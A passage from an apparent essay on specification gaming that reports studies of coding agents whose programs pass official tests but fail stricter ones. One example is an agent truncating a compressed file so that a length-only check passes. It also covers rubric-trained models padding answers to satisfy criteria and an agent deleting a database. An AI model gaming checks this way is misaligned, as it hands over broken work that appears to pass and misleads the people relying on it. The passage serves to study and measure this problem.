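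Of 4,487 passing programs, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one such test. In one task, a compressed file had to be smaller than another, and the official test compared only their lengths. The agent's code cut the end off the file whenever it was too long, so the test passed but nobody could decompress the file. Other agents had merely overlooked a case that the official tests didn't cover. The models were frontier systems from earlier in 2026, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. The failure rate ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on a benchmark with only 28 passing programs. It was 43.5% on DeepSWE, even though that benchmark's tests were written specifically to avoid this weakness.

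Yao and colleagues also asked whether better tests could have caught these failures in advance. On three of the benchmarks, tests that the system wrote from the task alone caught 13.4% of the failures. When the system also audited up to three agents' programs per task and ran the resulting tests on all the others, it caught 72.4%. They conclude that evaluators have to observe what agents do.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the second set of tests rejected 63.6% of all the passing programs, while the full audit had found fault with only 43%. Rejecting 63.6% of the programs at random would have caught about 63.6% of the faulty ones, so catching 72.4% is only a little better than chance. The tests written in advance caught so few faulty programs partly because they rejected only 11.8% of programs. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to underspecified prompts,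 which don't make clear whether an agent had to implement a particular behaviour. If they are right, some of the gaps are in the tasks themselves, and no set of tests can settle what those tasks should have specified.

### Do the patches ever end?

Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump suggests that patching a specification one gap at a time does not make it safe. When the user forbids the device from getting his mother out of a burning building by explosion, she falls from a window instead. The more plans an optimiser considers, the more likely it is to find a remaining gap, even if it isn't aiming to cause harm. Suppose that after many repairs, one plan in a thousand still exploits a gap, and that any such plan scores higher than one that does what the user intended. An agent that considers 100 plans, drawn independently, has a 9.5% chance of finding at least one that exploits a gap. If it considers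 10,000, it is almost certain to find one. Further repairs that remove 99% of these plans bring the chance back down to 9.5%, but an agent that considers a million plans is again almost certain to find one.

In rubric training, when researchers stopped rewarding isolated criteria, the model added material that satisfied whole groups of criteria. Prose specifications also grow. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) write that OpenAI's Model Spec evolves partly because the company keeps finding "new cases that require specification".

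Leaving out details about style is relatively safe, because a badly chosen heading does far less harm than a deleted database. In October, OpenAI removed most of the detailed style rules from the Model Spec and left more to users' preferences, which suggests that not every omission leads to trouble. This supports, at least for style, the argument against fuller specifications, which is that a model trained on a vast amount of human writing already knows most of what a request leaves out, so its principal has to supply only the unusual parts.

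The medical experiment offers better evidence, and it supports both sides. Before any rubric training, the model scored 54.1 on the clinicians' criteria. Nobody had listed those qualities for it, so it must have learned them in earlier training. Its score rose to 66.3 when the researchers trained it to imitate example answers from the same collection as the medical rubrics, but fell to 26.0 when they rewarded it for the listed criteria. Good examples have many qualities that nobody wrote down, and a score based on a list leaves those out. However, imitation also lowered the model's result on a difficult science test from 41.1 to 36.0.

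The effect of a longer list probably depends on how developers use it. It seems to help when they give it as an instruction to a model that already has reasonable habits, just as written limits helped in AM-Bench. But if they optimise the model for a long time using the list as the score, the model can lose those habits, and developers then need a separate fix for every quality the list omits.

General knowledge also can't supply private facts, such as which folder leads to the only copy of a file, and better training won't change that. Developers can correct a rambling medical answer in the next round of training, but if they first discover a gap when an agent deletes a database with no backup, the fix will protect only later customers.
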